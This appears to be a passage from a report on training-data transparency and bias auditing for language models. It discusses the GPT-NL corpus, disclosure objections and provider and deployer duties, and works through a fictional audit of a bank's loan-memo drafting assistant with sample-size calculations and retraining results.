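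IBM's score shows that a commercial company can disclose a great deal. Some developers go further and release the text itself. TNO, a Dutch research institute, leads the development of GPT-NL, a language model funded by the Dutch government. Anyone can download the public part of its training data, which *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes. It contains about 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 48 billion in other languages (mostly German) and 232 billion of computer code.

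The team adjusts the filters for each dataset by running a sample through them, sorting the documents by score, and reading examples near the cut-off. Van Oort and colleagues describe a language filter that rates dialects as "less Dutch" and would discard them at the usual threshold. Once the team sees this, it can lower the threshold for that dataset. The team then assigns each dataset a risk level for harmful language, personal information and poor quality, and publishes it. It generally trains the model fewer times on the riskier datasets. The team kept some old archives for their historical value, although they contain a lot of harmful text, and it warns users to inspect them.

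Publication lets an outsider find weaknesses that no summary form would reveal. Municipal council papers make up 39% of the Dutch text, and government announcements, other government documents, court rulings and parliamentary papers bring the total to about 63%. Officials, judges and politicians therefore wrote most of the Dutch, and many ordinary people appear in it as parties to a case. The team added translated YouTube transcripts, which make up another 17%, partly for their "author diversity". But the speakers spoke English or Spanish, so the transcripts add little of how people in the Netherlands talk.

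The choice of licences had a similar effect. To respect copyright, the team accepted web pages only if their owners had clearly allowed any use, including commercial use. It kept about 0.04 billion of the 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch web text that carried some kind of open licence, or less than 2%. People who post on forums seldom add a licence, so a rule that protects authors can exclude nearly everyone who writes informally. An auditor can measure the loss here because the team also published the larger collection.

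Even GPT-NL is not fully open. Roughly two-fifths of its Dutch training text, about 25 billion tokens, came from news publishers and other partners, and the team will release only descriptions of that part.

Open datasets can also have poor records. In a 2023 audit, Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and others in the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and that more than half of the licence labels were wrong. A developer who relies on those labels could make an inaccurate disclosure in good faith. The audit covered origins and permissions, but not how the data represent different groups. It also found that datasets closed to commercial use contained more of the rarer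 languages, more creative tasks and a wider variety of topics. A company that uses only the legally safest data may therefore end up with a less diverse training set.

### The case against fuller disclosure

Developers most often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Finding good data is expensive, and xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. This argument is plausible for a list of obscure but valuable sources, but much weaker for the figures a fairness audit needs. A rival that saw a filter's retention rates for two dialects, for example, would learn almost nothing about where the pages came from.

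Copyright exposure is a more awkward objection, because one stated purpose of the European summary is to identify sources for rights holders. A developer that names its sources may give evidence to people who want to sue it, and Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books shows how much can be at stake. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that a representative of OpenAI urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. The fear of being sued explains why developers resist disclosure, but it isn't much of a reason for the public to accept secrecy. It still hinders fairness research, because as long as any look at the data might produce evidence for a lawsuit, developers have a motive to refuse even auditors who have no interest in copyright.

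Privacy is the best reason not to publish everything. Web corpora contain billions of phone numbers, and a searchable copy would make them easier to find. Developers can remove personal details first, but it is hard to verify that they have removed them all. The GPT-NL team checked 100 documents and found no details that its software had missed, but with a sample that small, the software could still be missing details in up to about 3% of documents. Preference data and a bank's loan memos are even more sensitive, and few people would want a bank to publish its memos so that researchers could look for bias in them.

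Confidential access would largely answer all three objections. An auditor could write a program that counts groups and measures each filter's retention rates, and the developer would run it on its own machines and share only the totals. The auditor would have to choose the sample, see some of the passages, and confirm that the model had trained on that text, since otherwise a developer could offer a cleaner copy. Raman and colleagues support reserving demographic data about users for auditors and agencies, and they repeat earlier calls for auditors to have access, common standards and protection from lawsuits. Financial auditors already work on confidential accounts in a similar way. The public would still have to trust a report it could not check, so the totals should be published wherever they reveal nothing about individuals.

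The Knight Institute's brief supporting California, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), defends transparency for reasons that go beyond any particular audit. It argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about the systems that shape its information, and that disclosure laws can break that control. This is a good argument for having such laws, but it doesn't settle which facts they should cover. The first filings show that a general duty to disclose can produce little information.

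### Dividing the duties between providers and deployers

Raman and colleagues propose a different set of disclosures and divide responsibility between providers, who make general-purpose models available, and deployers, who use them for a particular purpose. They argue that nobody can define a fair outcome for a model with no fixed purpose, and that the law should therefore specify what information each party gathers instead of setting a threshold such as the four-fifths rule.

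Providers would study how their choices in pretraining and fine-tuning affect later bias. Those that couldn't afford to would release enough for outside researchers to do it. Providers would also disclose which deployers use their models and for what. A regulator could then see which lenders relied on the same model and might share its faults.

Deployers would disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the system adapts to each user, and what people use it for. They would also test the system before and after launch, using real and invented cases and evaluators from inside and outside the company. The bank could test the memo writer before launch by rerunning old applications and swapping names, then compare real decisions after launch and have an outside auditor repeat the work. Raman and colleagues warn against relying on complaints, because people often can't tell that a system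 has harmed them. An applicant may see her own refusal, but she doesn't see the warmer memo about someone else.

The proposal does not currently call for companies to disclose pretraining data. Raman and colleagues say this is because companies often consider the data proprietary and researchers don't yet know how to interpret it. They also worry that broad requirements would burden small firms and give the largest companies even more power.

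The point about interpretation has some force, since counts in training data have sometimes predicted models' behaviour badly. But researchers learned where counts work and where they fail only because some developers had published their data, so withholding data until the science improves would slow that improvement. The point also applies to some disclosures more than others. It is hard to predict how a given share of sentences about Black patients will affect a model. But a filter is faulty if it discards a much larger share of harmless pages in one dialect than in another, and so is a rating guideline that marks dialect down as unprofessional. Auditors can recognise both faults without a theory of training.

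A better division would keep most of the proposal and also have providers disclose retention rates by dialect and group, the rules behind each filter, who the raters were, and what instructions they had. Providers could do this without publishing the corpus, and the disclosures would make the deployer's tests more useful. Singapore's regulator already holds banks accountable for AI that they buy. A bank that knew its supplier's filters had removed most writing in a dialect would know to test memos about applicants who write in that dialect.

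## A worked audit of a bank's loan-memo assistant

A bank can start its own audit without waiting for its supplier to disclose more. Suppose a bank in the European Union has fine-tuned an open-weight model on 40,000 of its past credit memos, so that the model can draft new memos for loan officers to read. Before launch, the bank hires an outside auditor. The bank and its results are fictional, but the methods come from published frameworks and standards.

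### Use, groups and harm

The auditor first writes down the assistant's purpose, which is to draft memos for the officers who make the final decision on personal loans of up to €30,000. Each draft summarises the applicant's finances, describes their personal circumstances and ends with "approve", "refer" or "decline". Mortgages and business loans are outside the audit, so the bank can't use the results to justify extending the assistant to them. IEEE 7003-2024, a free standard on algorithmic bias from the engineering association IEEE, includes guidelines on setting and communicating such boundaries (IEEE, 2025).

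The main harm would be a refused loan. In a pilot, officers followed the draft's recommendation in 88% of cases, so most of any gap between groups in the recommendations would carry over into lending decisions. A draft could also belittle an applicant who gets the loan anyway.

The auditor decides to compare women with men, applicants aged 60 or over with younger ones, and applicants whose names suggest the country's largest immigrant minority with everyone else. The bank doesn't record ethnicity, and to use the AI Act's exception for sensitive data it would have to show a strict need. It will get little help from the technical standards meant to support the Act. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025) explains that the European working group on data was leaving this exception out, partly because it didn't know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly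 necessary". The bank therefore starts with name swaps, which require no records of ethnicity.

### Setting the target before counting

The bank wants the assistant to recommend "approve" equally often for applicants with similar finances, and to include unsupported doubts equally often in drafts about them. The board sets the threshold at 3 percentage points, though another board might reasonably have chosen 1. About 30,000 women apply each year, so a 3-point gap would mean about 900 fewer favourable memos for them.

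No published standard would have supplied the number. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), an international specification on unwanted bias, places acceptance criteria at the start of a project and tests of the data and the running model later. But it applies only to classification and regression, meaning systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers, so it covers the last word of each draft but not the two pages of prose above it.

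The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) includes measures of balance, diversity and representativeness, and covers documents as well as tables. Part 3 of the same series (ISO/IEC, 2024) sets requirements for managing data quality but doesn't define a detailed process, methods or metrics.

Two European standards are still drafts. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* defines ways to assess whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. The other draft, on managing bias, entered the German standards body's catalogue in November (DIN, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification", which leaves much of the definition to the bank, as Veritas did. In Davenport's June 2025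 outline of the draft, the section on measures of bias was still marked "help welcomed".

The auditor must also define an unsupported doubt, and at first defines it as any remark that casts doubt on an applicant's reliability without citing a fact from the file. The bank then pays eight recent applicants, including women back from parental leave and people over 60, to read 60 old memos. They object to "well supported by family", which the loan officers had considered praise, so the auditor widens the definition to include remarks that cast doubt on an applicant's independence.

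### How many memos the audit needs

The old memos about women and men describe different people, so the auditor is comparing two separate groups. Suppose 50% of the memos about men are favourable, meaning that they recommend approval. To detect a fall to 47% among women, the number of memos needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.2500 + 0.2491)}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}350$$

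Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. Detecting a gap half as large would require about 17,400 memos per group.

Finding no significant gap doesn't show that the gap is small, so the auditor writes a rule with three possible results. A measure passes if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies within 3 points of zero. It fails if the interval excludes zero and reaches 3 points or more. If the interval includes both zero and 3 points, the result is undecided and the bank must collect more data. With 4,350 memos per group, the chances of each result are as follows.

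| True gap | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 3 points | 2.5% | 17.5% | 80% |

A perfectly fair system would therefore pass only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 5,800 memos per group.

Matched prompts need far fewer files, because the finances in each pair are identical. The number depends on ψ, the share of files whose recommendation changes at all, and on d, the gap to detect:

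$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\psi}{d^2}$$

If 8% of recommendations change, about 700 files are enough to detect a 3-point gap.

### Where the 40,000 memos came from

The auditor uses a datasheet for the provenance record. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that describes its characteristics and recommended use. A dataset's creators answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. After trials with product teams, Gebru and colleagues reworded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. They also oppose automating the process, because they want the creators to think about what they are doing.

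The auditor asks whether the dataset was selected from a larger one. The bank's archive holds 52,000 memos, from which managers chose the 40,000 they considered well written. They kept 23,000 of 28,400 memos about men (81%) and 17,000 of 23,600 about women (72%). The auditor reads 300 of the rejected memos and finds that managers had mostly marked them down for length. Memos about women tended to be longer because officers explained career breaks. The bank decides not to select future training memos by style.

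Because of the datasheet, the auditor also checks how officers wrote the memos. Based on editing logs, about 1,900 of the memos appear to contain passages pasted from a chatbot, and nobody recorded which chatbot. The auditor tags these memos in order to calculate each later result with and without them.

A datasheet has no thresholds. Its creators write it themselves and may skip questions they consider irrelevant. The auditor discovered the managers' selection by comparing the answer with the archive. A more standard form may follow, since the US standards agency NIST is drafting templates for documenting datasets and models. It plans to offer the final version to a standards organisation, according to ANSI (2026).

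### Examining the pretraining data

The developer of the open-weight model hasn't published its corpus, so the auditor sends the developer five questions. The developer answers two, saying that the corpus includes Common Crawl and that a quality classifier selected pages that resembled encyclopedia articles. It won't disclose the classifier's threshold, the retention rates for different groups or who rated the model's answers.

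The auditor can still study public text of the same kind. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023), from Google Research, organises such work around three questions: who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two are associated. Users start with general questions and narrow them, because testing every combination would produce too many results to use. They fill in a short form for each analysis, as the auditor does here for older people.

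| Field | Auditor's entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Compare passages that mention an older person near "loan" or "debt" with similar passages about people aged 30 to 50 |
| Analysis object | The text itself, from an open sample of Common Crawl |
| Effort | Medium: two readers for four days |
| Dependencies | A search index and a list of 40 terms for each age group |
| Output | 124 of 400 passages (31%) present the older person as unable to manage money, compared with 48 of 400 (12%) for the younger group |
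| Action | Flag for output testing |

The "analysis object" field separates results taken directly from the text and results that depend on a classifier, which may reflect the classifier's bias. Díaz and colleagues tried the framework on C4 and found a similar pattern. The words most associated with "elderly" included "dementia" and "frail". C4 also had just under 50 million female pronouns and about 80 million male ones. They couldn't count nonbinary pronouns because they had no reliable way to tell singular from plural "they".

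The framework has no fixed list of groups, since the words and cues that identify people change with time and place. It also has no thresholds and doesn't link particular skews to particular harms. Díaz and colleagues knew of no comprehensive dialect classifier. They suggest actions such as adding, removing or tagging data, running more tests, publishing warnings and not using the dataset. The bank can't change the developer's corpus, so it adds tests on older applicants.

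### Comparing memos about similar applicants

The auditor next checks the 40,000 memos. For each memo about a woman, software looks for a memo from the same year about a man with similar income, debts, loan size and occupation. It finds matches for 9,600 of the 17,000 memos about women. In these pairs, 50.0% of the men's memos recommend approval, compared with 45.5% of the women's. The gap is 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 5.9, so the memos fail. Excluding memos with chatbot text only reduces the gap to 4.4 points.

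The default rates show no sign that the officers were responding to a real difference in risk that the matching missed. Among matched applicants who got loans, 3.1% of the women and 3.4% of the men later defaulted. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted.

The auditor then splits the pairs by the template in use at the time. Until 2019, the template had a box headed "household support", in which officers often noted a husband's income and treated the loan as dependent on it. The gap is 7.5 points in the 3,840 pairs from that period and 2.5 points in the 5,760 later ones. The later memos also fail, with an interval of 0.7 to 4.3 points.

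To check tone, two readers read 500 pairs of memos with names, pronouns and other signs of sex masked. They find unsupported doubts in 70 of the women's memos (14%) and 40 of the men's (8%), a gap of 6 points (interval 2.1 to 9.9). Both readers check 200 of the memos and agree on 94% of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. The auditor has also planted 40 memos with a known unsupported doubt, and the readers catch 34.

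Only 1,900 memos concern applicants aged 60 or over, and 1,400 of them have a match. Their approval rate is 1.0 point lower than that of younger applicants, but the interval for the gap runs from −2.7 to 4.7 points. The result is inconclusive, and the bank has no more memos to add.

### Retraining on a corrected set

The bank removes the 15,000 memos written on the old template. In 864 of the 5,760 remaining pairs, the man and the woman got different recommendations. Only the man got "approve" in 504 of these pairs, and only the woman in 360. Three officers decide all 1,728 cases again without seeing names or signs of sex. Reviewing only the women who missed out would have skewed the data in favor of women, since some of the men had also missed out by chance. After the review, the gap in the matched memos is 0.4 points. Editors also cut unsupported doubts from the 25,000 memos. In a check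 of 500 memos about men and 500 about women, such remarks appear in 2% of each group.

About 13,500 memos had no match, so nobody reviewed their recommendations.

To find out which change matters, the bank fine-tunes the model on four versions of the data. One is a random sample of 25,000 of the original memos, which shows whether a smaller training set alone would change the gap. The bank repeats the fine-tuning three times for each version, because the result of a single run could differ by chance.

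### Testing the drafts

The test uses 2,000 recent applications that were not in the training data, half of them borderline. Each appears once as a woman's and once as a man's, with names, pronouns and details such as parental leave changed to match. The team that fine-tunes the model doesn't see the test applications. Casper, Kolt and colleagues warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that developers who know the tests can adjust a system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

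| Training data | Gap in matched training memos | Gap in drafts | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 memos | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 to 5.1 | Fail |
| Random 25,000 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 to 5.0 | Fail |
| New template only, 25,000 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 3.3 | Fail |
| New template, corrected | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 | Pass |

The figures are in percentage points, and the gaps in drafts are averages over three runs. Reducing the size of the training set alone made almost no difference, so the improvement came from which memos the bank removed and corrected.

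The bank can deploy only one of the three corrected copies, and it chose the first in advance so that it wouldn't pick the one that scored best by chance. That copy's gap is 1.1 points (0.1 to 2.1), which passes. On borderline files, the gap is 1.6 points (−0.2 to 3.4), which leaves the result undecided. Following its rule, the bank tests another 2,000 borderline files, and the gap across all 3,000 borderline files is 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.5). This passes, although the true gap is probably not zero.

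The assistant passes both the age test and the name test. Changing an applicant's age from 45 to 62 on loans of three years or less lowers the approval rate by 1.4 percentage points (0.3 to 2.5), and replacing a majority name with a minority one lowers it by 0.4 points (−0.6 to 1.4).

After fine-tuning on the corrected memos, the assistant's wording still differs between women and men. Readers check both versions of 1,000 files and find unsupported doubts in 7.0% of the women's drafts and 3.8% of the men's, a gap of 3.2 points (1.3 to 5.1). Yet the corrected memos contained few such remarks and no difference between the sexes. The original model, without fine-tuning, shows a gap of 3.5 points on the same files. The remaining doubts therefore probably come from the developer's training, although the model might have picked up subtler cues in the memos that the editors missed.

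Most of the doubts are in the section on personal circumstances, so the bank removes that section from the drafts and has officers write it themselves. In a new test, the rates are 1.2% for women and 0.9% for men. This gap passes, so the bank launches the reduced version of the assistant.

### What remains unknown, and when to repeat the audit

The auditor's report lists what the audit did not settle:

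- whether officers treated the 7,400 women without a match fairly
- whether the remaining doubts come from the web text, the developer's example answers or its raters
- whether past memos were fair to applicants aged 60 or over
- how the assistant treats applicants who mention a disability, since no test file did
- how much the drafts change officers' decisions.

The bank can investigate the last of these after launch. For six months, officers decide a random tenth of applications before reading the draft. The bank then compares approval rates by sex between those applications and the rest.

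An audit also goes out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. They wrote about safety and security at leading AI developers, but a bank can adopt the same rule. The audit expires if the underlying model, the instructions or the memo template changes, if new memos make up more than 5% of the training data, or if the bank offers loans in another language. The bank also repeats the swap test every three months on new files.

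Seven months after launch, the developer releases a better version of its model. The bank fine-tunes it on the same 25,000 corrected memos, and the gap between women and men rises from 1.1 points to 2.6 (1.5 to 3.7). The new version fails, so the bank keeps the old one.

### The same audit with more or less access

The bank could see the model's parameters but not its pretraining corpus. Casper and colleagues distinguish three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's parameters and internal activity, and fine-tune the model. Evaluating the training data requires "outside-the-box" access, which covers data, documentation and methods.

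The table shows what the bank could have concluded with an open-data model, with the open-weight model it used, and with a closed service available only through the supplier's interface.

| Question | Open data | Open weights only | Closed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do drafts differ when only the applicant's sex changes? | Measured for the tested files | Measured for the tested files | Measured, but the supplier may change the model without notice |
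| Did the bank's memos cause the gap in recommendations? | Yes, as retraining shows | Yes, as retraining shows | Probably, if the supplier allows fine-tuning; otherwise unknown |
| Where do the remaining doubts about women come from? | The bank can search the text and retrain a small model without suspect passages | Probably the developer's training, stage unknown | Web text, raters, hidden instructions or output filters |
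| Did filters remove older people's writing? | Measurable if the unfiltered text is available too | Unknown; similar public text gives only a hint | Unknown |
| Can someone else repeat the audit? | Yes, given the bank's memos | Yes, except for the pretraining data | Only while the same version remains available |

The first row changes least. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that AI systems suit black-box audits well because an auditor can ask them the same question repeatedly, which is much harder with human recruiters. A bank using a closed service could therefore find the gap in tone, but it would have almost no way to trace the cause. It could still remove the section on personal circumstances, since that repair doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

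The loan-memo audit found the fault in the old template by reading the data. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and the loan-memo audit supports them when the goal is to find the cause of a fault.

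### What makes the audit credible

The bank pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the bank. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards against this, including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. In this audit, the bank fixes the fee in advance and pays it regardless of the result. The bank may correct factual errors in the report but can't edit the conclusions.

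The auditor copied the memos directly from the archive. If the bank had supplied a prepared file of 40,000 memos, nobody outside the bank would have known about the other 12,000. The auditor had to take the developer's two answers on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, with higher levels depending less on what a company tells its auditors. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible. By that reasoning, the audit's findings about the bank's memos deserve much more confidence than its findings about the pretraining corpus.

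Other people must be able to check the work. The auditor publishes the matching rule, search terms and code, but the memos stay at the bank because they contain private financial details. A second analyst runs the code there and gets the same 9,600 pairs. The auditor also reports the error rates, which count the six planted doubts that the readers missed. A different reader might miss more, and the regulator can hire one to test this.

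The eight applicants changed the definition of an unsupported doubt before the counting began. If the bank had consulted them only on the finished report, every table would still have counted "well supported by family" as praise. Eight people can't speak for all women or all older borrowers, but they noticed a problem with a phrase that the officers had used for years without seeing one.

The auditor also needs the power to require a change. The bank's product team wanted to keep the section on personal circumstances and print a warning above it. The contract didn't allow that, because it required the bank to repair or switch off any failing part of the assistant before launch.
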